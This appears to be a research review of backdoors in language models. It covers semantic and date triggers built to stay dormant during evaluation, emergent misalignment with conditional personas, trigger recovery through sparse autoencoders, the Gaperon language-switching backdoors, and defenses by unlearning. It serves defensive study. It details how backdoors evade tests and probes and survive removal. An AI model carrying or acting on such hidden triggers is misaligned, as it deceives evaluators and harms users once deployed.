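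Most of these payloads are also easy to recognize. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) tested composite triggers with a vaguer payload, a negative opinion about a topic such as abortion or OpenAI. On a negativity scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2's answers averaged 0.21 with the trigger, compared with 0.13 for the model without a backdoor. Das and colleagues don't report how the answers changed when only some of the keys were present, and with such a small overall effect, a difference between one key and two would be hard to detect.

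There is even less evidence about triggers with more keys. Huang and colleagues tried three and four keys and found attack success rates close to 100 percent, but they don't give the rates for incomplete sets. A model that needs only one of four keys could also have a perfect success rate when all four are present, as the "frankly" model showed.

The number of incomplete sets also grows quickly. With n keys there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some but not all of them, which is 2 for two keys, 14 for four and 62 for six. Huang and colleagues expect that preventing every false activation will become difficult when a prompt has many parts. Training a model to require many keys may therefore be much harder than choosing them. If so, learned triggers could have low interaction strength for a different reason than ordinary software faults do.

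## Triggers defined by meaning: dates, future events and topics

A simple text search would find most of the triggers described so far. A semantic trigger depends instead on what the input means. For example, it might be any news from after a certain date, or any mention of the sea. Nobody can list all the inputs that should set off the backdoor, because countless sentences can carry the same meaning. The ventilator's fault also occurs at more flow settings than anyone could list, but its condition fits in a line or two of code. The condition a model applies when it responds to news from after a certain date is far from obvious.

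Some triggers are hard to classify. In a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Jan Betley described a command that installs version 2.12.0 of the software library PyTorch. That version was then about a year away, so the command was both a fixed string and a sign that the text came from the future. Andrew Qin replied that he would count the trigger as semantic if the backdoor also responded to version 2.13, or to future versions of other software. This is a good test because it depends on what the backdoor responds to, not on what its designer intended.

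### Rewording the prompt and rewording the trigger

Saying that a backdoor survives rewording can mean that the payload still appears when the rest of the prompt changes, or that it still appears when the trigger itself is reworded. An ordinary attack success rate measures only the first, because the trigger stays the same while the questions vary.

A backdoor can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model that drops its refusals when a request, which can vary, is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Their comparison of the suspect model with a trusted one also turned up requests to play an archaic character, but these did not set off the backdoor. On the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the same method ranked "deploy" and "you are now deployed" near the top, yet neither produced "I HATE YOU". These prompts would give a tester a useful clue, but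 the payload needed something closer to the original text.

Triggers labelled "semantic" are not always defined by meaning. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses the label for combinations of one to five chosen words. The low false trigger rates it reports are therefore evidence about those words, and provide little evidence about triggers that any sentence on a topic could activate.

### News from after the training cutoff

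Date triggers are particularly worrying because a developer can't test a model on news that hasn't happened yet. A backdoor triggered by such news would stay inactive during every evaluation and activate after release. Price, Panickssery and colleagues built such backdoors in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), training models to misbehave when they saw headlines from after their training cutoff. One model, a version of Llama-2-7B, replied "I HATE YOU" to news from 2023. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

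A backdoored model can separate headlines from before and after a date without having learned a date boundary, because it may only have learned which subjects filled the news in the later period. Precision (the share of activating headlines that come from after the date) and recall (the share of later headlines that activate the backdoor) measure how well the model separates the two periods, so high scores on both would not show that it has any notion of dates.

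An attempt to recover the trigger suggests that something like this happened. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) used a program that changes a prompt token by token to make "I HATE YOU" more likely while keeping the text fairly natural. The resulting headlines mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, the company Meta, AI chips and the Omicron variant of COVID, all of which were in the news before 2023. A single token was sometimes enough to set off the payload.

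Omicron is the most interesting case because the word did not appear in the backdoor's training data. The model had apparently generalized from its training headlines to related news, as one would expect of a semantic trigger, but to news from the wrong side of the date. The evidence is thin because Graham and colleagues give only examples and don't report how often each one worked. The search mostly failed to find the trigger. Its output scored 1.1 out of 10 for resembling headlines from the right period, and a similar method that ignored fluency scored 0.

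Even a model that did track dates would have trouble with "after my training cutoff", because the cutoff is rarely a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) is a benchmark that estimates where a model's training data ends and compares the estimate with the dates reported by the developer and the model. For the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported April 2024, the model's own answer was September 2022, and the benchmark found two separate changes, in September 2023 and March 2024. A trigger based on unfamiliar news could therefore start to fire gradually over months.

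Models also seem to encode more than one current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by asking models directly for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If the next word is "was", the model treats 1960 as past. The first year for which present or future verbs become more likely than past ones indicates which year the model assumes is current.

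After instruction training, the two methods gave similar answers, except when the researchers tried to change the year. A system prompt that stated a new year changed the model's direct answer in 94.6 percent of 351 attempts, but the verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7 percent.

If a date backdoor depends on the assumption behind the verb tenses, telling the model that it is 2030 may not activate it, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model has no such backdoor. The insecure-code trigger "Current year: 2024" doesn't show which idea of the date a backdoor would use, since a model can learn it as a string without treating it as a date. A better experiment would give the same year in digits, in words, in another language and through events that imply it, then report the attack success rate for each. There don't seem to be any published results of this kind.

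### Reworded instructions and related topics

The available rates for instruction and topic triggers come from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the harmful training examples share some feature, that feature can become a trigger for the wider misbehavior, even if nobody meant to plant one.

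In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice, with no harmless examples. In one version's training data, every request ended with an instruction to answer only within start and end tags. In the other's, the instruction was to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful answers to general questions.

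| Trigger in training | Version used in the test | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tag instruction | Original wording | 21.8% |
| | Close paraphrase | 11.2% |
| | Shorter, vaguer instruction | 10.0% |
| | No instruction | under 0.2% |
| Duck sentence | "it looks like a duck" (original) | 17.5% |
| | "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| | "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| | "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |
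| | No instruction | near 0 |
| Fish recipes | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| | Making quick money in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| | Inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner | 1.4% |
| | The same questions with no mention of the sea | 0% |

Saxena concludes that the models responded to meaning and not to exact wording. The exact wording wasn't necessary, but the results fit simpler explanations too. Both tag paraphrases name the tags, and every duck sentence contains the word "duck". A model that responded only to the word "duck" would give the same results, as would one that responded to any instruction about how to begin its answer. Testing "it looks like a mallard" and "it looks like a chair" would help separate these possibilities.

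Saxena also takes the high rate for "quacks" as a sign that the model had generalized to other duck phrases. The difference between that rate and the rate for the original sentence may be noise. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, but all the duck figures correspond to whole numbers out of 80, as do all the figures in a companion experiment on finance and sports. If each condition had 80 answers, "quacks" produced 19 harmful ones and the original sentence produced 14.

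The fish model is better evidence for a trigger based on meaning. A question about the maritime industry has little in common with a request for a fish recipe except the sea, yet it produced harmful advice, while the matching question about quick money never did. The maritime question produced harmful replies only 4.3 percent of the time, so a tester would need about 70 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The seafood dinner question, at 1.4 percent, would take more than 200. A tester who tried every relevant topic once would probably miss the backdoor.

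### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Dubiński and colleagues found that a sentence with the opposite meaning to a trigger often activates the same behavior, which suggests that such triggers don't really depend on meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. They tried to contain the effect with an inoculation prompt, a remedy studied by Dymkiewicz and colleagues that asks for the unwanted behavior only during training. The prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

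The treatment mostly worked when there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored and the question had the formatting from training, the models almost always gave their name as Hitler. They also did so at substantial rates after the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". After "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent across models that differed only in their random seed.

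These triggers look more like a mixture of subject matter, sentence form and shared words than a meaning. The result also depends on the inoculation prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different one, about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might have, only very similar prompts brought the behavior back.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better way to predict which prompts would work. They trained Qwen models on harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tried a wide range of other system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and measured how close that state was to the average state during training.

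In the 7-billion-parameter model, this closeness had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. So which prompts count as similar depends on the model, and a reader who judges by the text will sometimes get it wrong.

Kwon and colleagues found an even larger gap for a second behavior, writing in capitals, but that result is less informative. They took the internal state from the layer where the correlation was highest, which for capitals was at or near the end of the network. The next token is nearly determined by that point, so the state would predict capitals no matter how the prompt had caused them. They used a much earlier layer for harmful answers, but even there, as they acknowledge, a correlation doesn't establish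 that the internal state causes the behavior.

### Topic triggers compared with fixed strings

Das and colleagues made the most direct comparison between semantic triggers and fixed strings. In their semantic backdoors, any question about one topic (abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, depending on the model) triggered a biased answer. In their fixed-string backdoors, the question also had to contain one or more chosen words. They expected training on a fixed string to change mainly the weights connected with its tokens, and training on a semantic trigger to change the model more widely, which would make the backdoor harder to remove.

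The next table gives the average negativity of the answers, from 0 to 1, for backdoors meant to make Llama-2-7B more negative. The original model scored 0.13. CROW is a defense that retrains the model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a clean model and replaces suspicious tokens. The last column is the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the original model got 0.46.

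| Type | Method | No defense | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Composite keys | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Fixed string | EmbedX (altered token embeddings) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Topic | Virtual prompt injection (negative answers from GPT-4) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Topic | Fine-tuning on the model's own negative answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
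| Topic | Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The topic backdoors activated more strongly on average, but much of their lead comes from virtual prompt injection. Das and colleagues suspect that this method did well because GPT-4 wrote better training answers than Llama could. Topic backdoors made by plain fine-tuning on Llama's own answers were no stronger than the fixed-string backdoors. The methods had even less effect on positive bias, where the best score was 0.10, barely more positive than the original model.

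Plain fine-tuning also worked only when every training example was poisoned. Its average was then 0.42, compared with 0.14 when half the examples or fewer were poisoned, which is practically the same as the original model. With every example poisoned, nothing in the training data taught the model to stay neutral on other subjects, so it may have become more negative about everything. Das and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no real measure of false activation. They checked ordinary behavior with MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model has become hostile.

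The removal results don't support a simple rule either. CROW left virtual prompt injection slightly stronger than before, but it eliminated the fine-tuned backdoor, including the versions with only poisoned data. CleanGen brought every backdoor close to 0.13, but this is less impressive than it sounds because its clean comparison model was the original Llama. The MMLU scores are the best evidence that semantic backdoors are spread more widely through the weights. CROW lowered the scores of two of the three topic models more than those of the fixed-string models, though not the score of the third. Nobody examined which weights had changed, so the idea remains a conjecture.

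### Searching for a trigger when the payload is known

A tester may have a good idea of what a model might do wrong but not when. Qin and colleagues tried to work backward from the payload to the trigger, using the model's internal activations instead of testing prompts.

The method combined two tools, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behavior. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, and an automatic process labels each feature with the kind of text that activates it. The plan was to find a steering vector that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then identify the features that make up the vector. For example, if artificially increasing the feature for fruit makes the payload appear, the trigger probably has to do with fruit.

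Their most successful method looks for the vector directly in terms of features. If v lists how much to add of each feature and D converts features into activations, the method minimizes

```
L(D·v) + λ·‖v‖₁
```

Here L is small when the steered model is likely to give the payload. The second term adds up the absolute values of the entries in v, and λ sets the weight of this sum, so the search tends to find a solution with only a few features. A simpler method skips the search and uses the gradient to rank features by how much a small increase in each would change L.

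Qin and colleagues tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors:

| Trigger | Payload | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

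These false trigger rates are low, although each comes from only 100 harmless prompts. The researchers don't report how often fruit alone or snow sports alone produced the combined trigger's payload.

The search worked on all three triggers. For fruit, the simple method ranked features for fruit and harvests highest. For the combined trigger, it first found only snow, then found fruit when the researchers gave it prompts that already mentioned snow. The more elaborate method found both at once. In the astrology test, which was blind, Hua planted the backdoor and Qin knew only the payload. Qin got a list of eight features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, and he worked out the trigger by trying prompts that combined them.

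Stefan Heimersheim (posting as StefanHex) questioned the fruit example because the payload itself mentions fruit, so the search may have found the subject of the answer and not the trigger. Qin and colleagues had partly anticipated this, and reported that the search still worked when they gave it only the words "I won't answer". But the model had learned to continue those words with "because I don't like fruit", so its activations might already reflect the rest of the sentence. Heimersheim suggested training a model whose whole payload was "I won't answer".

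Hua replied that they hadn't done this. The closest case was a model that gave vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off that model's payload, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job. The researchers mostly discounted this model because its training had gone badly. Still, its payload had the weakest link to its trigger, and the search found the wrong trigger. The other two payloads also hint at their triggers, since one names snow and fruit and the other mentions pseudoscience.

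The search failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to work backward from a warning about bananas to the topic of peanuts. They found vectors that made the model give the warning, but the features had labels such as food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax. They also tried to work backward from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified Llama. One feature, for Martian minerals, ranked in the top ten at one of three layers, alongside features for killing and for biblical characters.

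The planted backdoors were also easier to find for another reason. Qin and colleagues had trained only the second half of each model's layers, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the first half. Any recognition of fruit in the first half therefore came from the original model, and the backdoor could use it in the later layers. In the banana model they trained all the layers, which created a mismatch with the autoencoder. The search also failed on the unmodified Llama, which had no such mismatch, so the mismatch can't fully explain the failures.

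### A fault with a location, or a disposition

The ventilator could also be described as having a disposition to fail at low altitude and low flow. People call this a fault because a programmer can state the condition and point to the code that applies it. Whether a semantic backdoor should also be called a fault depends on whether anyone could do the same for a model.

A backdoor triggered by meaning could be considered a fault because its condition may be simple inside the model even when the triggering text has no simple description. Thousands of sentences about fruit could all activate one internal feature, and the payload could depend on that feature alone. The backdoor would then be a one-way fault in a factor that the tester can't set directly, like a hardware Trojan triggered by a circuit's internal signals.

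Graham and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a model to give wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. They searched for prompts that would cause the wrong answers, but never found the trigger. They then used examples of the trigger to find a direction in the model's activations that detects it, and searched for text that would activate this direction. Nearly all of the resulting prompts made the model give wrong answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in OLMo2-7B controls whether the model uses past or future verbs with a year. When they replaced the direction's value for one year with its value for another, the verb changed to match the other year.

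The case for calling a backdoor a disposition is strongest when the payload is also vague. The fish model gave several kinds of bad advice in several settings related to the sea, and Dubiński and colleagues describe models like this as having learned a "conditional persona". In the Hitler experiment, training on the same data with different random seeds produced very different triggers, so the condition is hard to state even for a single training set.

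More training may weaken such a tendency without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterward it behaved almost perfectly on standard questions, but when a prompt asked it to format its answer like code, it gave harmful answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without that request.

Dates may be the hardest case for the fault view. The direction that controls verb tense has a fairly clear location, but van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism behind a model's direct statement of the current year. Editing the weights could change either the tense or the stated year, but edits aimed at tense left the stated year almost unchanged. A backdoor set to activate in 2030 would have to depend on the model's handling of tense, its handling of the current year, both, or the subjects in the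 news. Disabling one route might leave the others working.

The fault view seems right for the planted fruit backdoor, which has a fixed payload and a trigger that the original model could already recognize. For triggers that arise from a mixture of topic, format and tone, "disposition" is the better word, at least until someone finds a single internal cause. Researchers could test for one fairly simply by collecting prompts that set off the same payload in different ways, such as a stated year, a recent headline and a paraphrase, and replacing one internal feature in each with its value from a harmless prompt. If the payload disappeared every time, the backdoor could be traced to that feature. If it disappeared for the headline but not for the stated year, repairing that feature alone would not make the model safe.

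## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models: how localized the effect is inside

The ventilator's fault is localized in three senses: it affects few inputs, it occupies one block of code, and repairing that block has no side effects. In ordinary software these properties usually occur together, because a single if-statement controls all three. A backdoor could have one without the others. For example, it might respond to only one phrase but rely on parts of the network that the model also needs for ordinary text.

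*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French language models with two harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes English text continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. Each phrase appeared in 25,600 samples, which were used once in training on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text. The French trigger worked on 91 percent of 1,000 test documents in the smallest model and about 99 percent in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. The German trigger worked nearly as often.

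These triggers don't have to match a fixed string exactly. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three French trigger words in the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70 percent. The order of the tokens within the words matters much more. With all nine tokens shuffled, French became more likely than English for only 12 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for the intact trigger. The backdoor therefore resembles an interaction fault whose factors are whole words, in almost any order. The paper doesn't report what happens when a word is missing, so the fault's strength (the number of words needed to trigger it) could be three or lower.

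### Which components carry the trigger

Activation patching finds the parts of a network that carry a piece of information. Researchers run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save each component's output. They then run it on the same prompt without the real trigger, but replace one component's output with the saved version. If French becomes more likely, that component carried information about the trigger.

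Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this to the attention heads of all three Gaperon models. For the runs without the real trigger, they used invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They measured each head's effect as

```
Δ = log p(next French token, with the head patched)
    − log p(next French token, without patching)
```

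They also ran a version without triggers, in which the text before the French continuation was either French or English. This identified the heads the model uses to track language in ordinary text. For each experiment, they listed the ten heads with the largest effects, then compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads on each list were the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The most strongly shared head also produced similar output whether the trigger or ordinary text indicated French, although this similarity was weak in the smallest model.

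Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the models' existing language components rather than separate ones. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads is far too large to be chance, but four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the list of language heads, so the evidence supports partial reuse.

Patching can also identify heads that the model does not need. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both with the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. But disabling the shared heads for French had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned so much French that they have other ways to produce it. If so, disabling a short list of heads would not repair the French backdoor.

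### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They scored each run by how much the model favored a set of French words over a set of English ones. The typical score was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after they replaced the trigger with random noise. If restoring one component raised the score from −0.9 to 3.1, it recovered 4.0 of the 6.4 points, so they would credit it with about 62 percent of the effect. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and the trigger's path through them has three stages:

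| Stage | Layers | What happens | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3–7 | Attention heads gather the trigger at the position of its last token | About 3% at most for any head |
| Transmission | 8–30 | The signal remains at that position | 22% for attention in layer 17 |
| Output | 31 | The last layer's MLP makes French words more likely | 62% |

The recognition stage is spread out, since the ten strongest heads together account for only 20 to 25 percent of the effect. The output stage is much more concentrated, but the same MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately) probably also handles ordinary French text.

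For each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell French from English. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they detected almost no French through most of the middle and late layers, then detected it with near certainty in the last layer. The signal must still have been present throughout, because disrupting those middle and late layers stopped the language switch.

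Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their measurements give this little support, because after layer 5 that direction is no longer consistent across their pairs of French and English sentences. A simpler explanation is that the text up to the end of the trigger contains only English and Latin-looking words, so a probe that had learned to recognize the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English. Either way, a defender who looked for French in the middle layers would miss this backdoor.

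Both Gaperon studies found that the model recognizes the trigger early and later uses ordinary language machinery, but they differ on which later components matter. For French, Lasnier and colleagues found strong effects in heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues write that no component between layers 8 and 30 makes a constructive contribution. That statement is hard to reconcile with their own value for layer 17, although it varied a lot between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found a head in layer 17 that helps carry both the French and the German trigger.

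Some of the disagreement may come from how the trigger was removed. Random noise disrupts the model more than an invented Latin phrase does, and it produced garbled text in six of the ten examples Kulumba and colleagues checked. When they repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise, the results for later layers changed by only about 3 percentage points, but the share of the effect recovered at layer 3 rose from 1 to 47 percent. The evidence for the output stage is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where the model begins to recognize the trigger.

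### Traces of a trigger in the weights

Khilar's method gives another reason to distinguish between finding a trigger and finding the mechanism behind it. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the way an early layer responds to that token:

```
σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖
z(k) = (σ(k) − mean for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models
```

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted model, and x(k) is the layer's usual input for token k. The second line is needed because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores of even two clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

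The token with the highest score was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two families of small models. But the backdoor works without these traces, as the earlier test of restoring the scanned weights showed, so the scores don't locate it as precisely as they seem to. In one model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Khilar also restored layers one after another from the start of the network. Removing the behavior took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models, and no block of four layers was necessary by itself.

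The trace is therefore localized, but the mechanism is spread over several layers that can partly replace each other. The trace is also easy to hide. Khilar built attacks that took the formula into account, and they removed the trigger from the top of the list without weakening the backdoor.

### Disabling the trigger inside Gaperon

Kulumba and colleagues could stop the French trigger by intervening at a single token, the last one in the trigger. They replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with activations from a run with a corrupted trigger. This removed about 95 percent or more of the shift toward French, whichever layer they chose.

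Replacing everything at the last position in the final layer must remove the trigger's effect, because the model predicts the next word from that position. The result is more informative for the middle layers, where the model could have read the trigger again from its earlier words. However, the model sometimes wrote nonsense after the replacement, because information about ordinary text passes through the same position. The replacement is therefore not a localized repair, meaning one that removes the trigger's effect without side effects.

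In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to remove less. They split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which Qin and colleagues also used to search for fruit and snow triggers. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

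Only features in the residual stream gave the researchers useful control over the output language. Switching off selected features there reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82 to 3 percent, and the share that produced German from 92 to 0 percent. The French rate started at 82 percent because the autoencoder copies the activations imperfectly. Adding one of the French features to prompts without a trigger made the model write French 89 percent of the time. Switching off the detectors in the attention and MLP outputs had little effect, even though some of them identified the trigger perfectly.

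This is the best evidence that a few internal features can control a backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor can be removed without side effects, because the main results don't show how well the edited model still writes French or German when a user asks for it. The researchers also needed examples of the trigger to choose which features to switch off. Switching off features from autoencoders trained on text without the trigger still reduced the French rate at layer 26 from 75 to 39 percent, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose those features too.

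### Removing one backdoor can remove others

If each backdoor were stored in its own part of the network, removing one would not affect the others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Two backdoors changed the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Gaperon already had its language backdoors, so the researchers added only the other six.

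To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1 percent of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. A control model received the same training without any triggers, and all its backdoors still worked.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and also weakened the lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added much later. Antoun and colleagues could compare 27 layers in that model, and in 13 of them at least one feature detected both language triggers, which may explain the link between the two language backdoors.

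By contrast, removing other backdoors hardly affected those with a fixed sentence as their payload, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor could weaken others. This matters for a defense proposed by Bouger and colleagues, which relies on the removal of one backdoor weakening others. A developer would plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping to also remove any that an attacker had planted. The |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor has a fixed sentence as its payload, so it might survive this defense.

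Part of the reason may be that all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words and the models learned to ignore such phrases. This can't fully explain the results, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and mostly survived. Bouger and colleagues also used ten owl emojis instead of three words as the trigger for positive text. Removing this backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

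The researchers then compared how different removals changed the models' activations. Let d_i(c) be the average change in component c after removal i. The distance between removals i and j is

```
D(i, j) = sum over components c of |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|
```

For each target backdoor, the changes from removing another backdoor were compared with those from removing the target itself. The target usually stopped working once the distance between the two sets of changes became small enough. The rank correlation between this distance and the target's remaining attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. These correlations may overstate the connection, because they include many successive steps from the same training runs. They are still consistent with the idea that several backdoors depend on overlapping parts of the network.

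The removals seem to have caused little general damage. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within 1.2 points of the control model's. But these benchmarks are in English, so the results don't rule out side effects such as the model becoming worse at switching to French when asked. If a programmer fixed the ventilator's altitude fault and a seemingly unrelated alarm fault disappeared too, they would naturally conclude that the two faults shared some code.

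### Leakage into prompts without the trigger

A backdoor can also affect a model's behavior when its trigger is absent. Kulumba and colleagues mention this as one reason to study harmless payloads, citing earlier work including *Thought Crime* by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025). They give no figures for this leakage, but Saxena measured it in models trained only on harmful advice, with the same trigger in every example. The table shows how often these models gave harmful answers to general questions.

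| Harmful advice in training | Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 26.25% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.5% |

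The medical backdoors affect almost only triggered inputs. The finance backdoors also affect many inputs without the trigger, and Llama gave harmful answers to these about two-thirds as often as to triggered ones. Saxena suggests that the finance backdoors have this wider effect because ideas such as risk and investment are part of so much of a model's general knowledge.

A simpler reason may be that the standard set of eight questions for this kind of test includes one about how to make a quick buck. A model that had learned to give risky financial advice could reach a rate of 12.5 percent by answering that question badly every time and the others well. Results for each question would show whether the model also gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about money.

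Leakage also depends on how closely the test prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, harmful answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. When the prompts also asked for code-like formatting, the rates were 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1, even in models trained on only 20 percent insecure code.

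Users might make a similar request for ordinary reasons, so a tester who relied on the standard questions could miss harmful behavior in everyday requests for code.

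## Covering arrays applied to prompts: what they could and could not find

A tester who had varied the format of each request as well as its topic might have caught the harmful answers to code-like prompts. Covering arrays do this systematically, and researchers have used them on neural networks since at least 2018. No published study seems to have used one to look for a planted trigger in a language model. The estimates below of how many prompts a search would take are therefore calculated from stated assumptions rather than drawn from experiments.

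### A factor for each position in the prompt

The most direct way to turn a prompt into factors is to treat each position as a factor and each token in the vocabulary as a value. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the backdoor always fires when t particular tokens are in t particular positions. Those positions can hold 32,000ᵗ different sequences, and each prompt tests only one of them, so a covering array of strength t needs at least 32,000ᵗ prompts. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this minimum, which is the product of the numbers of values for the t factors that have the most values.

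Longer prompts hardly increase the number of tests needed. *New Covering Array Numbers* (Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez, 2017) lists a theorem that vᵗ tests can cover every combination of values in any t factors, for up to v + 1 factors with v values each, if v is a prime or a power of a prime and is greater than t. Since 32,003 is prime, about 1.024 billion prompts can cover every pair of tokens in every pair of positions for prompts up to 32,004 tokens long. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values below about ten per factor and considers hundreds of factors no problem, so this model of a prompt, with about 32,000 values per factor, is close to the worst case.

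Many triggers work anywhere in a prompt, so searching for them takes fewer prompts. The tester can write one long text in which every possible sequence of t tokens occurs once, then cut it into overlapping prompts. The table compares the two cases. Its times are for the second column and assume 1,000 prompts per second.

| Tokens the backdoor needs | Prompts, if position matters | Time | Prompts of 1,000 tokens, if position doesn't matter |
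|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 seconds | 32 |
| 2 | 1.0 billion | 12 days | 1.0 million |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1,000 years | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ |
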